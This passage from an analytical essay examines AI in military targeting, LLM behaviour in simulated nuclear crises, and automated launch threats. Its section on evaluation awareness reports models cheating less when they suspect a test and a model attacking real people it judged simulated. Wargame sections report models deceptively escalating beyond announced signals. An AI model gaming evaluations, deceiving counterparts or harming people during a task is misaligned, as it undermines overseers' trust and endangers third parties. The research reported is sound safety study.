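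Software that saves time doesn't have to shorten reviews. Before the war, 20 people using Maven in one American army corps had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army could assign some of the people it saved to checking targets, or use the extra capacity to strike more targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, praised AI for helping leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". That speed may not have brought the expected strategic benefit. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November.

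### The Minab school

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit an elementary school and the pharmacy next to it in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. By June the US government had not officially admitted causing the deaths, though it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

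Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. In March, officials said the mistake was probably "human error in wartime" and not the result of new technology. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude, which worked with Maven, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. But The Decoder wrote that Claude had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

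These accounts are mostly compatible. American intelligence still listed the building as part of a military base, so the same error could have led Maven to recommend it and an officer to approve it. The officer would then have had formal authority but no independent information. An hour of review would not have helped if the officer had only looked up the same entry again.

In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cited reports that an analyst had raised doubts about the site as early as 2019, but that the military kept revalidating it as a target. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, blames this on a missed note and computer systems that did not share information. Israeli officials told the Washington Post (2026) that nobody had discussed this target with Israel's armed forces, which could have been another check.

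Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives a more troubling explanation. Sources told Cohen that databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets. Better software could fix much of the problem if the analyst's note never reached the commanders, but if they saw a warning and carried on, the software had already worked. Both failures may have occurred, and a US official told Cohen that mistakes had built up over years and at several levels. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

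If the CNN account is right, automation bias in the strict sense was not the main cause, because the commanders overruled a machine's warning. They could also have postponed one doubtful target out of 1,000 with almost no effect on the campaign. Pressure to keep up the pace can apparently make a veto fail even when the other conditions are fairly favourable. Kahn and colleagues argue that standing orders to trust an AI too much could do the same harm as an individual operator's bias.

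Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarizing another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven that help it flag inconsistent intelligence and assess whether a building is civilian. Maven still can't correct the military's official databases. The flags would be much more useful if a doubtful target automatically dropped off the list until a named officer had checked it. Someone in a hurry would then have to do extra work to strike the target, rather than to stop the strike.

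### Whether AI could buy time and improve judgment

The Minab case also supports using more AI, at least to check targets. According to Kaine, publicly available data clearly showed that the building was a school. A program that compared every target with recent images and public websites could probably have found this in seconds, while an analyst with 1,000 targets might never have looked. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely get such tools because they rarely ask for them. He warned that AI that only copies existing military tasks may just make the same mistakes faster.

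*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. AI has improved greatly since then, so these results are better evidence of the danger of deploying a system too early than of what a current system could do.

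A simple sum shows how much time leaders would gain if AI recognized a missile launch sooner:

decision time = missile's flight time − time to detect and assess the attack − time to send and carry out the order.

In an invented example, the missile's flight takes 30 minutes and each of the other two steps takes ten, which leaves the president ten minutes. If AI halves the time for detection and assessment, the president has 15. But if the missile comes from a nearby submarine and takes only 15 minutes, the president has no time even with the faster system. For the saved minutes to help, leaders would also have to use them for checking, and a military that valued speed for its own sake might use them to launch earlier.

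### Reviews, firebreaks and slower retaliation

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that cover AI. These comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews examine nuclear and related systems to reduce the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. The organization doubts that these assumptions still hold, partly because few nuclear officials understand advanced AI and few AI developers understand nuclear operations.

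A review every few years would miss changes to a model that its developer updates every few months, so any significant update should trigger a new review. Reviewers should test people as well as equipment. The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike would have passed an inspection that checked only whether the alerts worked. A better test would give crews a realistic false alarm and a superior demanding an answer, then record whether anyone objected. This test would have to run on separate equipment, because in November 1979 data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system and appeared to show a massive Soviet attack.

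The Arms Control Association proposes automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks would work best against actions that software can recognize easily, such as an AI agent trying to send a launch order or aim a missile at a known nuclear base. They would do little to stop a misleading assessment from persuading a president to give the order. A firebreak that relied on a list of forbidden targets would also need an accurate list, which the planners of the Minab strike lacked.

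Independent warning channels address misleading assessments more directly. Suppose a satellite network and a radar network each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if a tenth of each network's false alarms come from a shared cause, such as an AI program that misreads data from both, this will happen about once in 27 years. Adding a second sensor network therefore achieves much less if the same software interprets both. At least one channel should reach leaders without passing through the AI, even if it is slower and less precise.

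Requiring two channels to agree makes a real attack easier to miss. If each channel would detect 95% of attacks and their failures were independent, both would detect the same attack only about 90% of the time. A state that must launch its missiles before they are destroyed might find that unacceptable, but a state with submarines at sea could retaliate after the first explosions confirmed the attack.

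Longer decision time depends on the same ability to wait. The Arms Control Association urges nuclear powers to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, which would strengthen a president's veto more than any improvement in software. With hours instead of minutes, officers could compare sensor readings, call the other government and look for options that the AI had left out. This would be easiest for the United States, which keeps many of its warheads at sea, and hardest for a state that expects to lose most of its weapons in a first strike. Even the United States would have to change its procedures, training and declared policy, since a president who has rehearsed only a ten-minute decision may not think to take longer.

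## How AI models behave in simulated crises and negotiations

Whether a leader would overrule an AI adviser matters most when the advice is bad. There is no public record of AI advising a government through a nuclear crisis, so researchers study how language models behave in simulated ones.

This research grew partly out of work on board games such as Diplomacy, in which seven players bargain in private and then move simultaneously. Their promises are not binding. By 2021, programs could play a version without conversation at a superhuman level. In 2022, Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, finished in the top 10% of players who had entered more than one game in an online league.

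Researchers next tested models in wargames. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries, while another model determined the consequences of their decisions. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options. The models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

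### One turn of Payne's crisis game

Most of these experiments gave models little chance to build a reputation or learn about an opponent. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, designed a longer game to give them that chance. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself.

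The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and better technology, while Beta has 347 warheads and a much larger army. On each turn, both models go through the same steps without seeing what the other is doing:

1. The model assesses the situation, its own skill at forecasting, and how far it can trust its rival's statements. It sees what the rival announced and did over the last five turns.
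2. It predicts the rival's next action and rates the risk of a miscalculation.
3. It announces a public signal and privately chooses an action, which may be different. It also has to explain how the action fits its prediction.
4. The program reveals both actions. The side with the more escalatory one gains territory in proportion to the gap, and fighting wears down both sides' forces.
5. If an action is at the nuclear level, which starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, there is a 5–15% chance of an accident that moves it one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident learns that it was one.
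6. The game ends if either side is five points ahead on territory. Otherwise the signals and actions go into the record and the next turn begins.

The 30 actions range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Limited nuclear use scores 450, and a threat to destroy major cities scores 850.

In one game with a deadline at turn 20, Gemini predicted on turn 19 that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several battlefield nuclear strikes and wrote that it would hit only military targets. An accident then turned the strikes into full-scale nuclear war.

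### What the models did

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average action score, no deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average action score, with a deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 64% | 79% |
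| Signals that matched the action | 72% | 75% | 50% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side took an action that scored 450 or more. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, and newspapers widely repeated the figure. The figure may be too high, because a threat against cities also scores more than 450, even if nothing is fired. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to the maximum.

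The models often did not do what they had announced. In minor confrontations Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but it went further than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its highest-level ones. This was sometimes deliberate. *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's own account of the study, quotes Claude explaining that a sudden escalation would exploit its rival's expectation of restraint.

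Payne concludes that threats rarely worked. Rivals de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". After actions that scored 450 or more, he puts the share at 18% in one count and 14% in another. But the 73% of threats he counts as failures include those after which the rival stayed at the same level, and some of these may have deterred the rival from escalating. A fair test would also compare the 27% with how often rivals de-escalated without being threatened.

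No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 wargame studies, has said that AI seems to understand escalation but not de-escalation, according to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*.

Deadlines reversed the ranking, with Claude's win rate falling from 100% to 33% and GPT-5.2's rising from 0% to 75%. Claude's average scores show that it hardly changed. It lost mainly because GPT-5.2, cautious in open-ended games, became as aggressive as the others. Three of Claude's four defeats were to GPT-5.2. In one of them, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 of 12 and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

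Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training that rewards answers people judge harmless, and that the prospect of certain defeat can override that restraint. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training for outsiders to check this. Whatever the cause, a laboratory that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have been badly misled about how it behaves.

### What the rules rewarded

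The scoring largely explains why none of the models made concessions. A model that concedes loses territory unless its rival concedes even more, and it gets no credit for peace or for lives saved. The models couldn't see the scores, but they could see how the territory changed after each turn. In Payne's game one side's gain is always the other's loss, so there is no compromise that both sides prefer to war, as there can be for real leaders.

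The game also leaves out much of what makes nuclear weapons a deterrent. It ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out war on the same turn, so a state that launches alone faces no automatic retaliation from surviving submarines. Threats against cities also gain much less territory until one side has used a nuclear weapon. Payne meant this rule to reflect the importance of first use, but it also rewards the side that uses a nuclear weapon first.

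A critique on the forum GreaterWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to the simulated accidents, which could only make an action more aggressive and occurred 46 times in 21 games. Each nuclear-level action carried a 10% risk of an accident, so a side that took ten had a 65% chance of at least one. Payne's totals include the results of these accidents, so GPT-5.2 appears to have reached all-out war in 14% of its games although it never chose to. The critique also points out that no more than about 11% of any model's actions were at or above the level of battlefield nuclear use. That share of actions is much less alarming than the figure of 95% of games, though even one nuclear strike per game would be cause for alarm.

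The win rates rest on very few games. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins fell at random among its 12 games against other models, all six would be in the eight deadline games about 3% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the deadline may not be the whole cause, because the deadline games also used different scenarios. In one, the models were told that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". The cleanest evidence comes from a contest over mineral deposits, where the instructions mentioned neither invasion nor nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 won both of its games there by using nuclear weapons. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) is better designed to test the effect of deadlines, because it makes a fixed end date a separate experimental condition.

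Payne's strongest defence is that the models behaved very differently under the same rules. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond a warning that they might use nuclear weapons. The study is therefore better evidence of how the models differ than of how often any of them would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

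### The same model under other rules

Two studies from August 2026 also tested GPT-5.2, with opposite results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a game against a rival that had no nuclear weapons. The instructions told them to win and ruled out retaliation. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93–100% of runs, even when its side was already winning comfortably.

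In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI gave models no reward for winning. They collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In scenarios about a crisis or war, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear force less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, and nuclear threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

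| Test | What the model stood to gain | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Territory, with more turns to come | Scored 450 or more in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A last chance to avoid defeat | Scored 450 or more in every game |
| Touchent | Certain victory without retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing, as it only gave a recommendation | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

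The rows count different things, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But the range is far too wide to describe GPT-5.2's tendency to use nuclear weapons without also describing the situation. Claude's results vary too. The version in Payne's game habitually escalated, while the slightly newer one that Jensen and colleagues tested was among the least forceful models in a crisis.

Small changes to the wording can change what a model does. When launching was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs but in none of the Japanese ones. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese, with the same English prompt, lowered the rate to 37%. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often wrote about moral cost and millions of deaths, which the prompt never mentioned. The language made almost no difference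 to GPT-5.2 and several other models, because they launched nearly every time.

The models' choices also depended on which country they advised. Jensen and colleagues found that, in otherwise identical scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, since some countries do threaten nuclear use earlier than others. But if a government used a model to predict a rival's behaviour, the prediction could reflect little more than the rival's reputation.

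Models could also give a different answer when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, shuffling the options, and got five identical answers for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the crisis questions, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A more consistent model isn't necessarily safer, since Gemini was the most consistent and also recommended nuclear use most often.

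### Negotiation and foreign-policy advice

Models also have to decide when to cooperate. In a 2025 study, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Over about 32,000 decisions, Google's models exploited cooperative partners, OpenAI's kept cooperating even with opponents that exploited them, and Claude adapted to its opponent. Payne saw similar differences in the nuclear game, although he tested newer models there.

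The models ranked differently on arms control. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with arms-control agreements in 72% and 69% of answers, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59% and 56%. Claude refused more often than most, despite its restraint in a crisis. A defence ministry that chose a model because it rarely recommended nuclear threats might find it unhelpful in treaty talks.

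The refusals are less worrying than they look, because the models could only accept or refuse. They could not, for example, agree on the condition that inspectors be let in. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which is how most arms-control negotiations begin.

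*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people over a wider range of foreign policy. Groups of American graduate students had played countries and organizations in exercises on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire, making an economic, a security and a political choice in each round. Six models then received the same briefings and options. In the first round, their choices matched the students' between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%.

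Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students' decisions roughly 17–33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched them about as often as random picking would have. The models also chose harsher measures as the exercises went on but mostly justified them in terms of cooperation and stability, so a reader who saw only the explanations might think the advice was milder than it was.

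None of this shows that the students were right. They weren't experienced diplomats, and a second group of students might have disagreed with the first almost as often as the models did. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, partly because experts disagree so much that the study would need a great many of them. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, instead compares eight models with the record of real territorial crises between 1945 and 2015. One advantage is that the leaders in those crises knew the danger was real.

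### When a model suspects a test

Models in a simulated crisis may not believe the danger is real, and newer ones are more likely to notice that they are being tested. Researchers can look for such suspicions in a model's written reasoning, but this method may become less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

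A model can notice a test and still behave normally. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test influenced a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. It criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

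In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a programming task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by mentioning a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected how often the previous version cheated. This was a quick experiment on one task, but it suggests that some models behave better when they think someone is checking.

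Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, the earlier Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found in replications that the model often decided, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked even though, if asked directly, it would say that the attack would harm real people.

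Both effects are a problem for wargames. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. A model that launches nuclear weapons in that setting may just be playing to win. That behaviour still matters, because an AI system in a command centre could mistake a real crisis for an exercise, as Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

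The models in these crisis studies are all older than Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Good behaviour in a wargame is harder to interpret, because a newer model that never recommended a nuclear strike might be more restrained or just better at recognizing the test.

### Advisers, agents and similar models

These studies show that a single answer from an AI adviser is worth very little, although they can't predict what AI would do in a war. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An officer who asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing that advice, but one who wants it can ask up to five times and have a 67% chance of getting it. Staff should therefore have to report every run and what happens when they change the wording, the country or the deadline. They should also let the model propose its own options, because the benchmark's fixed choices often left out conditional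 cooperation.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI could help stability most by exploring how a crisis might unfold, rather than by making decisions. The evidence fits that exploratory role better, because models' varied answers are useful to a planner looking for dangerous paths but would be much less useful to a president who has ten minutes and wants one recommendation.

Autonomous agents are riskier because they make many decisions without a person checking each one. In the benchmark, Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons in 1.9% of its crisis answers. At that rate, an agent that made 50 independent decisions of the same kind would have about a 62% chance of choosing nuclear use at least once. No government is proposing to give an agent that choice, but the risk also adds up over repeated decisions about smaller actions, such as firing on a ship or disabling a radar.

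In Payne's game, no model ever told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, even though the instructions prompted it to consider doing so. Models also tended to treat a rival's accident as deliberate. Armed forces that use AI agents could automatically report malfunctions to the other side, instead of letting the agent decide whether admitting one is to its advantage.

It is less clear what would happen if two rivals relied on similar models. Payne ran only one game of each model against itself, each in a different scenario. Claude's game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, after each copy had found the other's threats believable and escalated anyway. The two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without a nuclear strike. Gemini's game reached the nuclear level on the first turn. The effect of similarity on stability seems to depend on how cautious or aggressive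 the model is.

Shared errors would be more dangerous. If both governments' AI advisers misread accidents as attacks, each would confirm the other's fears, and neither leader would hear a dissenting view. Using different models wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Jensen and colleagues found that models differed most on escalation, so the two sides might badly misjudge each other when deciding whether to escalate. Governments could look for dangerous combinations of models in advance by running their own system against those a rival is likely to use, hundreds of times with varied deadlines. They would still have to guess what instructions and secret documents the rival had given its models.

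## Whether automation makes threats more effective

A leader who distrusts an AI's judgment might still want it to control nuclear weapons, because this could make a threat more believable. If a program launches missiles whenever its sensors detect a particular event, the launch doesn't depend on a president who could lose his nerve at the last moment.

### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

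Few goals short of survival would justify a nuclear attack on a state that can retaliate. The target knows this and may ignore a threat to launch one. Allies may also doubt threats made on their behalf, as Charles de Gaulle did when he questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris". Even a nuclear attack on a country without nuclear weapons could bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies.

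Schelling's solution was brinkmanship, in which a state deliberately raises the risk of nuclear war because it can't credibly threaten to start one on purpose. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, because both would die, but a climber who moves closer to the edge makes a credible threat because he might slip.

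A state can also make a threat more credible by making it harder to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window, in full view of the other, can no longer swerve. Leaders do something similar when they stake their reputation on a public threat, put missiles on high alert or let junior officers launch them. But someone still has to decide to fire, and that person might refuse. Automatic launch would come closer to throwing out the wheel because it wouldn't depend on that person's decision.

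### When the target gives in

Let r be the chance of disaster that the target expects if it resists, D the loss from that disaster and Y the cost of yielding. A target that wants to limit its expected losses yields when

r × D > Y.

If D is 1,000 and Y is 10, the threshold is 1%. A target that puts the risk at 0.8% resists, but it would yield if its estimate rose to 1.2%. A small rise in perceived risk can therefore be enough, and the coercer doesn't have to convince the target that it would probably launch. But if yielding means abandoning an ally and Y is 400, the threshold is 40%, and the target would still resist after the same small rise.

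This assumes that yielding removes the danger. If a risk r₀ remains after the target complies, the condition becomes (r − r₀) × D > Y. Suppose automation raises r from 0.8% to 1.2% but also creates a 0.5% chance of a mistaken launch whatever the target does. Resisting then adds only 0.7 percentage points to the risk, so the target still resists, and both sides are in more danger than before.

### What past threats achieved

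In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) doubt that nuclear weapons help states compel others. They examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. Nuclear-armed states got everything they demanded without using force 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other states. The difference was not statistically significant once they accounted for factors such as conventional strength and the stakes. In 1956, for example, Britain had nuclear weapons but failed to persuade Egypt to reopen the Suez Canal. Sechser and Fuhrmann also argue that leaders avoid brinkmanship because they dislike giving up control. If so, few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to launch.

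Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found the opposite in a study of 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises: the state with the stronger nuclear arsenal was more likely to win. Kroenig argues that the stronger state expects to lose less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. In the formula, halving D from 1,000 to 500 doubles the threshold from 1% to 2%. Charles Glaser, a specialist in nuclear strategy, objected in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable that Kroenig had not overcome the older case against superiority under mutual assured destruction. A leader who would lose most of his cities either way may care little that the rival would lose more.

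The two sides also dispute each other's data. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85% of the cases in the database Kroenig drew on contain no coercive threat. Kroenig (2013) replied that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data produced "bizarre" results, in which weaker states seemed to be better at coercion. He and two colleagues then used Sechser and Fuhrmann's data in Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014) to show that all 49 compellent threats by nuclear-armed states since 1945 were against states with fewer nuclear weapons or none. They concluded that superiority makes states more willing to attempt compellence. Part of this pattern was unavoidable, though, because the United States had the largest arsenal until the late 1970s and so had no superior state to threaten.

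Most of these cases provide little evidence about nuclear threats, because nobody made one. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) found only ten compellent nuclear threats since 1945. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat against Japan in 1945, the threat in the Cuban missile crisis, where both sides gained something, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. If the ten were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

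Downes and Glaser think the nuclear balance rarely predicts who will win a crisis, because a state that expects to lose usually drops out early, and the crises that continue are between two determined opponents. The balance matters more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan. By this reasoning, an automated system would have more effect on a target that had not expected one than on a target that had considered the possibility before entering the crisis.

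### The Estonia experiments

No government is known to have used automatic launch to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested such threats with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin controls the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

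The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. The first survey included sentences saying that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The researchers dropped those sentences from the later studies because they might have exaggerated the effect. Each member of the public read one of the two versions, while MPs read both in random order.

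The table compares the automated threat with the same threat under Putin's control.

| Measure | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of a launch if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
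| Believed chance of a mistaken launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the advantage of automated threats was somewhat inconsistent across the studies. Only the first study found that automation made the threat both more believable and more effective. Among MPs, automation made the threat more effective but not more believable, even though greater credibility was supposed to be the reason it worked. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The MP result is also imprecise, since the nine-point difference amounts to about ten of the 117 MPs and the reported significance level implies a plausible range of roughly 1 to 17 points.

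Making the threat explicit mattered more than automating it. Respondents first read a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Putin's explicit nuclear threat then raised MPs' opposition to defying him by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automation added another 0.18. A leader could therefore get about two-thirds of the combined effect without giving up any control.

Explicit threats also caused a backlash. Compared with the vague warning, they made the public see Russia as more threatening, and made people more willing to raise defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation didn't add significantly to this backlash, perhaps because people were already so alarmed. But a leader who made an automated threat instead of a vague warning would have to expect the full backlash. Rearmament takes years, so a leader desperate to win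 an immediate crisis might accept that.

The fear of accidents complicates the first study's result. Respondents thought automation raised the chance of a launch by 12.3 points if NATO defied the threat, but they thought it raised the chance of a mistaken launch by slightly more, even if NATO held back. By the second formula, they had no extra reason to yield, yet they became less willing to resist. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident could itself encourage a target to back down, but that would be reasonable only if backing down got the system switched off.

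MPs on average still favoured defying the automated threat, although they put the chance of a launch at 39%. If they were following the yielding formula and D was 1,000, they must have put the loss from abandoning Estonia at more than 390. A 1% threshold is therefore a poor guide to how a government would treat an attack on an ally. That threshold may fit a smaller demand better, but Schwartz and Horowitz didn't test one. Their respondents faced no real danger, and most MPs would not take part in the actual decision.

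### Perimeter and the problem of secrecy

Perimeter, the Soviet system for passing on launch authority after a nuclear attack, was only partly automated. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, who still decided whether to launch. The system in the Estonia scenario, by contrast, launches automatically.

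Perimeter and an automatic launch system meant to protect a conquest would have very different triggers. Perimeter was designed to respond to a nuclear attack at home. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for something else, and a threat to retaliate for one is believable even without automation. A system protecting a conquest could be triggered by a conventional aircraft, which radar could much more easily misidentify. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call Perimeter fundamentally defensive because it was meant to guarantee retaliation even if Soviet leaders were dead. It is a precedent for automating part of a second strike, but there is no known precedent for using automatic launch to protect a conquest. However, Russia, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, has made no public commitment to keep people in control of nuclear weapons.

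Moscow kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it could not have frightened Washington into concessions. In the formula, r is what the target believes. A system unknown to the target may increase the real danger, but it gives the coercer no leverage. A secret system can still reassure its owner, because leaders who trust it have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

Announcing an automatic system may not be enough to make a threat much more effective. *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) cites an index of Russian nuclear threats and international responses that had reached 257 pages by June 2023, so one more statement from Moscow might not impress anyone. If a working system would raise the perceived risk by 12 points, but the target thinks there is only a 25% chance that it is on, the announcement would add three points.

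Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make its claim more believable with a demonstration. But a demonstration would show only that the system could launch, not that it was switched on or that nobody could override it. Letting a rival inspect the software could help the rival hack it. The state also has a strong reason to keep a hidden override, and the rival knows that. The Estonia experiments avoided this problem by having intelligence agencies confirm the order.

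### When both sides commit

Throwing out the steering wheel wins a game of chicken only if the other driver sees it in time and can still swerve. If each side has an independent 50% chance of committing itself before it learns what the other has done, there is a 25% chance that both will commit and neither will be able to stop, even if both want to.

*Out of the Loop* suggests that a target could weaken nuclear threats by declaring that it will not back down. This might work against Putin, who could reconsider. It would be much more dangerous against a program that launches when it detects an aircraft, because the declaration can't change what the program does but makes it harder for the target to back down.

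War could also start even if both sides keep to their limits. If an automatic system has a one in 10,000 chance of a false trigger each day, the chance of at least one false trigger over a 90-day standoff is about 0.9%. With two such systems, it is about 1.8%, and a launch by one would probably set off the other.

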